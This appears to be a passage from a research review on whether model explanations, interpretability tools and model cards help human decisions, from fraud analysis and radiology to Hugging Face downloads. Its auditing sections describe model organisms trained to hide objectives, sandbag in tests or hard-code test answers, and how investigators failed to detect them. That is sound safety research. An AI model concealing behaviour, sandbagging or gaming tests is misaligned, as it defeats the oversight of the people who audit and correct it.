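| Information shown with the order | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
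| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

None of the real explanations significantly changed the revenue lost or the accuracy, compared with the score alone. Random features did about as well as the real explanations. The explanations also made the analysts slower. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue. Accuracy can be misleading here because someone who approved every order would be about 85% accurate and would let all the fraud through.

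The analysts felt more confident with real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with explanations, but they passed about as many orders to senior colleagues as before. They rated the fake explanations much lower, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were no worse.

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their results dramatically different from the first experiment's. That is true for the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. One possible reason is that analysts who expect little fraud approve too many orders when half are fraudulent. The results for explanations differ less, because the apparent benefit in the first experiment could have been chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change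 mattered most.

Both experiments depend on three people. In the second experiment, the analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then, which would make the fake ones look less harmful than they are.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) discuss the second fraud experiment, which they worked on, alongside one about choosing reviewers for scientific papers. At large conferences, a model suggests reviewers for each paper and an organiser picks the best match. In a simplified version of this task, participants standing in for organisers matched a summary to the right article. Highlighting from standard explanation methods made their choices significantly worse, although most participants thought it helped. In one example, these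 methods did not highlight a passage about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

The researchers also designed their own highlighting, which marked similar passages in the two documents. People who saw it did better than those who saw only the model's score. This highlighting shows people the evidence they need for the task without explaining the model. Chen and Talwalkar conclude that existing explanation methods are not useful for decisions. That conclusion is too general to draw from three analysts and a simplified task, and a factory experiment contradicts it.

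### Factory workers and radiologists who benefited

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heat maps with workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed faults such as a missing component. Each image appeared next to a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the fault might be.

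Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faulty boards a worker rejected and the percentage of faultless boards the worker approved. Someone who approved every board would score only 50%. The researchers ran a similar experiment in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions, or abnormal patches, in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion.

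| | Factory workers: score alone | Factory workers: score and heat map | Radiologists: score alone | Radiologists: score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the factory workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 3 to 12 points and 1 to 8 points, so both benefits are probably real but their sizes are uncertain. The maps did not slow people down in either experiment.

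With heat maps, the factory workers followed more good advice and overruled more bad advice. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. Workers who saw only the quality score did much worse than the AI.

The radiologists' improvement was narrower. With heat maps, they found the same share of lesions but raised fewer false alarms. The published percentages imply that false alarms fell from about 32% of the clear X-rays to about 23%. This matters because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan. But the radiologists also overruled less of the AI's wrong advice, as lay people often do when they see explanations. The benefit outweighed this harm because the AI was usually right; the published figures suggest it was correct on about 45 of the 50 X-rays.

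The results for wrong advice are weak evidence in both experiments because the AI made only about five errors in each set of images, and a different five might have been easier or harder to catch. No group saw an uninformative heat map, so some of the benefit could have come from the heat maps simply making people look more carefully.

### Possible reasons for the different results

The factory task was unusually easy to check. A worker could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component was missing. This takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues gave the task to people recruited online, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the workers. So the difference from the lay experiments may have more to do with the task than with who performed it.

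A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch too, but deciding whether it is a lesion is the difficult part of the job. A fraud analyst has even less to check. The time since a customer's last purchase may have raised the risk score, but it doesn't show whether the order is fraudulent.

Some medical explanations let users check only part of the AI's advice. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. Highlighted lesions helped them catch errors at particular spots, but did not let them check how the system had combined the lesions into an overall stage. A highlight that covers too large an area does not help even with checking particular spots. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of AI for a muscle disease, the seven radiologists complained that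 the maps were "very broad and generic" and often marked the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model.

In Jabbour's experiment, anyone could see from the highlighted bones on the biased model's map that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but the clinician still had to work out whether the patient had pneumonia. The factory heat maps, by contrast, showed workers directly where to find the evidence for the answer.

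This also suggests that the heat map may have helped the factory workers simply by showing them where to look. They spent about five seconds on each board, and those without a map had to search the whole image. If that explains the result, an arrow would have worked just as well. The heat map would still be useful to Siemens, but the result would not be evidence that workers benefit from understanding a model.

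The quality of the model could also matter. Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier study found a benefit of only 1.5 points because it also showed participants a biased model, which may have reduced their trust in the AI. Their description matches Jabbour's experiment, but the biased model made the clinicians in that experiment much less accurate. If they had lost trust in the AI, they would have ignored much of its advice. In the fraud experiments, the analysts saw only orders about which the model was uncertain, so even a perfect explanation would have described a weak prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that the model probably relied on the same signals as the analysts.

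Feedback is less likely to explain the difference. Senoner and colleagues found a large benefit and Amarasinghe and colleagues found none, but neither team describes telling participants during the task which answers were right. Feedback might still have helped the fraud analysts. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them within one experiment, for example by giving the same workers precise and blurred heat maps from a good model and a poor one.

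### Limits of vignettes and short trials

The answers to Jabbour's vignettes did not affect anyone's health, and the fraud analysts judged old orders whose outcomes were already settled. People may be more careful when a mistake has consequences, or less careful at the end of a long shift. Clinicians at work can also order another test or ask a colleague, which might catch an error that would have counted as final in the experiment.

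Faults and lesions were also more common in Senoner and colleagues' experiments than in ordinary work, appearing in 14% of the images in each experiment. Everyone saw the same images, so the comparison between groups was fair, but the benefit could be larger or smaller where faults or lesions are rare.

In some areas of medicine, researchers have barely begun to test explanations with the people who will use them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies of AI explanations for breast X-rays and found that few tested the explanations with the people who read the X-rays. None of the experiments described here followed patients to see whether explanations improved their health.

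Short trials, such as a 35-minute session, also can't show how people's habits change over months. The fraud analysts seem to have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help them. People may come to depend too much on explanations that do help. After months with heat maps, a factory worker might stop looking at the parts of a board that the map leaves blank, and would then miss any fault that the AI missed.

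## Auditing exercises that test interpretability tools

Engineers and auditors use explanations to look for flaws in a model, often without knowing whether it has any. Researchers test interpretability tools for this purpose by planting a flaw in a model or its data and counting how often investigators find it.

### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant had charts from SHAP or from a tool that draws a separate curve for each feature's contribution. The researchers used census records and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and designed questions around six problems that data scientists often meet at work. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless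 engineer might when ages are missing. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

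Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but were no more likely to voice suspicions about it or consider it unready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

Everyone in both studies had a tool, so neither study could show whether the tools helped. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group without one. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model, such as which change to a person's record would reverse the prediction. People without a tool got 59% right and took about 20 minutes on average. People with one of four tools got 41% to 44% right and took three to five minutes. Those with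 a tool often picked an answer that looked obvious from the chart but was wrong.

The comparison is imperfect because people without a tool could open hints, and at least one hint contained a chart that the other groups saw automatically. But people with interactive tools opened just as many hints and still scored about 41%. A better explanation is that the charts made people feel they understood enough to stop.

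People may not reject a flawed model even when a tool clearly shows them the flaw. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in a set of training photos against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, so that a model could classify the animals by the background alone. Feature attributions highlighted the backgrounds, but people who saw them rejected this model less firmly than models with other faults.

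In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues argue that it is harder to find an irrelevant cue that nobody suspects. Attributions have often helped people confirm a suspected cue, but seem to be much less useful for revealing an unexpected one. This is a serious limitation for auditors, because they could test a suspected cue, such as an image's background, directly by changing it.

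The same limitation applies to an audit that used no interpretability tool. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model that could only query medical prediction models found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. However, its instructions listed the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script written with the same knowledge found every planted flaw.

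### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Researchers test a tool by comparing how often investigators with and without it find the flaw. If 45% of those with the tool find it and 35% of those without the tool do, the tool's uplift is 10 percentage points.

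In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which human teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. The game showed that people can uncover a hidden objective. But there were only four teams, and the autoencoder was one of several techniques, so these results don't show how much it helped.

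Investigators did worse in a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, after training two of them to sandbag, or hide their abilities in tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly. A tool that reads models' internal activity had correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but it also gave false alarms, and the team found its results hard to trust.

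Auditing games with human teams are slow, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use AI investigators, which can repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to compare many tools on many models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

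Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit the behaviour when asked.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic. In each run, it questioned a model through chat and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. In most conditions, the investigator also had one extra tool. It did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, or nearly 900 runs per set.

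Some of the tools only change how the investigator prompts the model:

- Prefilling makes the model's reply begin with words that the investigator has chosen.
- Text completion has the model continue a piece of plain text outside the chat format.
- User sampling has the model write a message that a user might send.

Each of these also had an automated version, in which another language model wrote a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts and the investigator received all the results.

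The interpretability tools read or alter the model's internal activity. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The logit lens shows which words the model's activity makes most likely partway through its computation. Steering adds a fixed pattern to that activity to push the model's answers towards a trait such as honesty.

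| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the investigator found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on documents and then, using the weaker of two methods, trained not to admit their behavior. On these models, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and with the stronger method, nine of the 12 tools tested, including those not based on interpretability, did worse than chat alone,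 and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

Some tools helped much more with particular models than they did on average. One of the easiest models was hostile to AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with automated prefilling or text completion. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

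None of the interpretability tools helped with the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. Automated user sampling helped in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training. When these models wrote messages as a user, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this.

### Why good evidence did not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce real evidence of a hidden behaviour without helping the investigator identify it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

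In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it. Automated text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but with the manual version the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs. When the investigator could prefill the model's response, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

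Other tools distracted the investigator. When it could read summaries of 50 test conversations produced by Petri, an automated testing program, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. The summaries did help it detect models that agreed with users who were wrong, raising its successes from 17 runs to 41. Steering models towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the investigator followed these leads.

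The investigator also failed to interpret good evidence. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder provided a strong clue, showing features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for this kind of cheating. The language model in Guo and colleagues' autoencoder experiment also made little use of informative features.

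The gap may look larger than it is because of how Sheshadri and colleagues identified good evidence. In one of their checks, the language model judging whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour already knew what that behaviour was, which makes clues much easier to recognise. Still, a tool's design can matter a lot. Text completion was useless when the investigator had to operate it, but the automated version raised the investigator's success rate by more than 20 points. Interpretability tools might benefit from similar work, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered much of the noise out of their autoencoder results.

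The scoring was also more generous than a real audit would be. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses at what it is. An auditor who treated ten suspicions about an ordinary model as findings would raise many false alarms, as Taylor's team did with the innocent models.

### Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on unexpected behaviour that models showed without special training. They ran a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator picked out odd behaviour and edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

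In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma's explanation gave the range for inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. The names apparently caused the error, since it occurred in only one run after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

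These experiments provided questions with known answers. In a form of counterfactual simulation, a second AI system, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The predictor either had no tool or could call one of three tools up to five times: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the model's internal activity at a chosen word.

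The table gives results for 1,294 questions about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
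| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

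The tools did influence the predictors' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 8% to 16% of the questions, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the overall benefit was close to zero.

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of 479 sampled edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation itself.

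Some descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

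*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. On some tasks used to test these tools, the descriptions contained nothing that a language model couldn't get from the original input. A tool can therefore appear to read internal activity when it has only inferred something from the prompt. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the tool with a model that sees the same prompt but not the activity.

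Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in the August study don't require an interpretability tool, because anyone who can use the model could run the edited prompt and see what happens. Developers use the tools on harder questions, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues reply that researchers can check a tool only on questions with known answers, and that failure on these is a bad sign for the harder ones. Their argument is reasonable, but weaker if the harder questions depend on a different kind of internal information. They also tested only tools that read internal activity, because a predictor that could alter the activity might come close to running the experiment itself.

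Another defence is that interpretability tools are best at suggesting ideas, which investigators can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder in this way. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. In every case, the first three guesses included the tool's suggested cause at least 60% of the time. The test is small, and Karvonen and colleagues wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. They accept that a tool could still be useful when an investigator has to search many conversations or has no particular behaviour to explain.

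### Whether planted flaws are like natural ones

Interpretability tools have helped in some auditing games but not with natural behaviour, perhaps because planted flaws are easier to detect. Training a model intensively on one habit can leave traces of that habit throughout the model's internal activity, even on unrelated prompts, so an investigator can look for concepts that have no connection to the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing would have looked out of place.

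Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects the success of interpretability tools. They used seven methods to train small language models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but each tool's success still varied greatly between methods. The habit was especially hard to find in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles revealed it in 16.3% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Mixing the habit into a model's original training data, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise, also tended to make it hard to find.

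These results suggest that interpretability tools would work less well on a real model than they do in many auditing games. The tools also worked best when they could compare the flawed model with the original, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

Planting a flaw in a model can damage it in ways that make a tool look worse. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, simply questioning them worked at least as well as any tool that reads internal activity. Most of those tools did poorly overall.

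Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models that had learned to give only yes-or-no answers. The original training had made these models worse at ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the base model's. The new method was gentler and largely avoided this damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation for one of nine tools, but it means that a tool's failure on a planted flaw isn't conclusive either.

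Researchers can reduce both problems by planting the same flaw in several ways and checking that the model otherwise behaves normally. AuditBench partly does this with its four versions of each behaviour, and average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a real hidden flaw. If it is the hardest group, their results give little reason to expect current interpretability tools to help.

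### Whether AI investigators can stand in for people

A human expert might use these tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Haiku could write only 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, before it had to make its guesses, whereas Taylor's team spent 240 person-hours on five models. An expert could also learn over several audits which signals to ignore. Hong and Roth's prediction experiment suggests that people and models may not benefit equally from an explanation, although there the models appeared to gain more.

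Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a tool's design may matter less as AI investigators become more capable. However, more capable investigators might not benefit from interpretability tools, since models much stronger than Haiku got no benefit from similar tools in the August study. The predictors in that study had a different task, though, because they had to judge a proposed cause, whereas AuditBench's investigator had to discover a behaviour from scratch.

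The human studies show some of the same failures. The data scientists in Kaur's study accepted suspicious charts and stopped looking, much as the AI investigator asked fewer questions once it had Petri's summaries. Taylor's team struggled to separate real signals from false alarms. These similarities make it less likely that the gap is specific to AI investigators, but they don't show that a tool would help people and AI systems equally.

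If developers hand more of their audits to AI systems, results like AuditBench's will apply directly to the tools' actual users. There is much less evidence about human investigators of language models. Marks and colleagues studied only four teams, and Taylor and colleagues studied one, with no comparison team working without the tools.

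## Model cards: experiments and download records

Mitchell and colleagues expected organisations to use model cards when deciding whether to adopt a model. Most of the evidence on whether cards affect these decisions comes from Hugging Face, which publishes models' cards alongside their download counts.

### Adding cards to 42 models

In an experiment reported in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models in November 2022. All 42 dated from 2021 or 2022, were among the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and previously had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote the new cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November and 16 the following week. They then compared the models' average weekly downloads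 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the uploads.

Downloads also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to cards, so the team tracked 92 control models that met the same conditions but got no new card. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treated group:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · Treated + β₂ · After + β₃ · Treated · After

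Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the experiment. "Treated" is 1 for models that got a card and 0 for controls, and "After" is 1 for the later weeks and 0 for the earlier ones. The division makes both groups average 1 in the earlier weeks, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0. The control group's average then changes by β₂ and the treated group's by β₂ + β₃, so β₃ is the effect of the cards if downloads in both groups would have changed by the same proportion without them.

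| | Change in downloads with new cards (95% confidence interval) | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 26 models | 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | 2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second batch, 16 models | 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

In the first batch, β₃ is 0.022 − 0.024 = −0.002, which is close to zero. In the second, the treated models gained significantly more than the controls. Liang and colleagues summarise the two results as a moderate increase, but an average of such different results isn't very informative. The two confidence intervals for treated models don't overlap, so the difference between the batches probably wasn't due to chance.

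They suggest that Thanksgiving hid the effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. The same holiday applied to the control models, whose downloads rose slightly.

The choice of models could also have affected the results. Liang and colleagues drew the controls at random from the models that qualified, but they don't report choosing at random which models would get cards. If the 16 models in the second batch were already attracting more interest, their downloads might have risen anyway. The team calls for larger, randomised studies.

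### What a rise in downloads means

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people were choosing better. If a card warned that a model does badly on medical text, a hospital engineer might read it and pick a more suitable model. The card would then have improved the decision while costing the model a download. A card that mentioned only the model's strengths might attract more downloads and lead to worse choices.

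Downloads can also rise without anyone reading the card. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, explain that Hugging Face uses labels to index models for search, and some of those labels come from the card. A new card may therefore just make a model easier to find. The download count also includes downloads by automated programs, so it is an imperfect measure of human choices.

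Researchers could learn more by adding an accurate warning to a random half of a set of model cards, then checking whether the people the warning applies to choose a different model. Download totals alone can't show this, since they don't record what anyone wanted the model for.

### Why popular models have better cards

In October 2022, 43% of the roughly 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues say this highlights how important cards are in encouraging adoption. However, large companies and research groups have staff to write cards and also produce models that people would want anyway. Popularity can also lead to documentation, because developers have more reason to describe a model that has thousands of users.

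A few very popular models can also dominate such a figure. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,207 models for sentiment analysis, which means classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. The top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of downloads. If downloads are nearly as concentrated across the whole site, the 90.5% mostly reflects whether the most downloaded models have cards.

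In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 models with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to research papers and source code. The team also recorded 31 features of each model and dropped the redundant ones. Given the remaining features of one popular and one unpopular model, a program could pick the more downloaded one about 86% of the time.

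This predicts popularity well, but it doesn't show what causes it. The number of files in a model's main folder was also an important predictor, and few people can be choosing models for that reason. Wu and colleagues nevertheless use their findings to advise developers who want more users. Longer cards may well help, but the best evidence for this is still the experiment with 42 models.

### What most cards leave out

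Readers can't learn about a model's weaknesses from a card that omits them. Among the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. When models without cards are included, each of the last two figures falls to about 7% of all models on the site.

The most downloaded models had more complete cards. Of the top 100 cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. But 89% of those limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production". Such a general disclaimer may protect the developer, but it does little to help a reader choose between models.

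Chakraborti and colleagues found a similar shortage in June 2024. Of 456,545 ready-to-use models, 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2% had documentation of risks. The two studies detected sections differently, so their figures don't establish a trend.

Developers who reported evaluations were much more likely to document risks too. But among 789 language models in a public ranking, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competition for rank draws developers' attention away from risks.

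Some omissions make a model hard to use. Kadasi and colleagues had four people check 39 items on the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment models. The checkers found nothing about bias, risks and limitations for 96% of the models. For 23%, they couldn't tell which output meant positive and which meant negative, because the model returned only labels such as "Label0".

Automation may be the easiest way to fill some of these gaps. About 85% of the environmental impact sections in the 2022 cards came from tools that wrote part of the card while building the model. Such tools can record energy use or training settings, but they can't easily identify which uses a developer would consider unsafe.

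### Popularity, performance and reported scores

Someone who can't learn much from the cards may choose the most popular model instead. To see whether this works, Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 sentiment models on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, then compared their ranking by downloads with their ranking by performance. The correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. After further training on the test tasks, most of the correlations were slightly below zero.

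Popularity predicted performance poorly on these tests, but users may have chosen more sensibly than this suggests. One of the paper's main examples of an overrated model ranked 12th by downloads and 266th on easy tweets. It is a model for German text, and the tweets were in English, so its users probably had good reasons to download it. Since the top 100 models had almost all the downloads, the order of the other 400 depends on very small numbers of downloads, which would weaken any correlation.

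Card completeness was also a poor guide to model performance, with correlations of at most 0.23. It correlated much more strongly with downloads, at 0.62.

Kadasi and colleagues retested models and found that about 88% scored lower than their developers had reported. That figure covers only models with a comparable reported score, and about 60% of the models had no reported score. Most cards didn't identify the test data, so the retest used public data of a similar kind. Models usually perform best on data like their training data, so an honest developer's model could easily score lower on the retest. The evidence therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance.

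The result still gives people choosing a model reason to doubt that it will score as well on new data as it does on its card. On a new set of 1,000 Reddit comments, the models' average score was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.74 on their cards. Some of the gap reflects the difficulty of the comments, since the people who labelled them often disagreed.

### Questions that users ask

Users' questions give some idea of what they want from a card. Each model on Hugging Face has a page where people can ask its developer questions. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected 11,278 discussions containing questions and classified 419 questions from a random sample. They compared these with the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

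A card that followed the template would have answered 178 of the questions, or 42.5%. Half of the 178 were about basic details such as how the developer had trained the model or whether its licence allowed commercial use. None belonged in the template's sections on ethical considerations or caveats. Only one was about performance for combinations of groups, such as older women, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card largely to provide that information.

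Of the remaining questions, 82 were about how to run the model and 19 were about the memory or hardware it needed. Toma and colleagues reasonably recommend adding sections on both. These would save users time, but would mostly help people who had already picked a model.

Only about ten of the 419 questions were about how a model differed from others or which one to use, so these discussions contain little evidence about how people choose models. Cards could still influence the choice, since people who rejected a model after reading its card would have had little reason to post a question.

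In 22 cases, the user asked a question that the card already answered, so publishing the information wasn't enough for them to use it. Some of these users may not have opened the card, and others may have missed the relevant passage.

### Whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems

An experiment can show what people do with a document in front of them. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested a datasheet, which is like a model card for a dataset. It explains who collected the data, how, and what the data is suitable for.

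Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a fictional request from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use face recognition to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. They also got 171 photographs from a proposed training set. About 71% of the photos showed men and 89% showed white people, so a model trained on them might make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white. Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to also receive a datasheet, which noted that the people in the photos were mostly white and male, and that they might not have consented to the photos being used.

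The engineers had about 25 minutes to plan their work while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal problems.

| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical problem | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
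| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet, although nobody told them to. Seven engineers noticed a problem while working, four of them while reading the datasheet. Another engineer, who had already noticed a problem, joked that much of the datasheet was irrelevant to the task. The same engineer said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photos.

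These comments make it plausible that the datasheet helped, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If the datasheet had no effect, a difference as large as seven out of 11 against four out of 12 would occur about one time in five. Boyd could also see from the recordings whether an engineer had a datasheet when judging what counted as noticing a problem.

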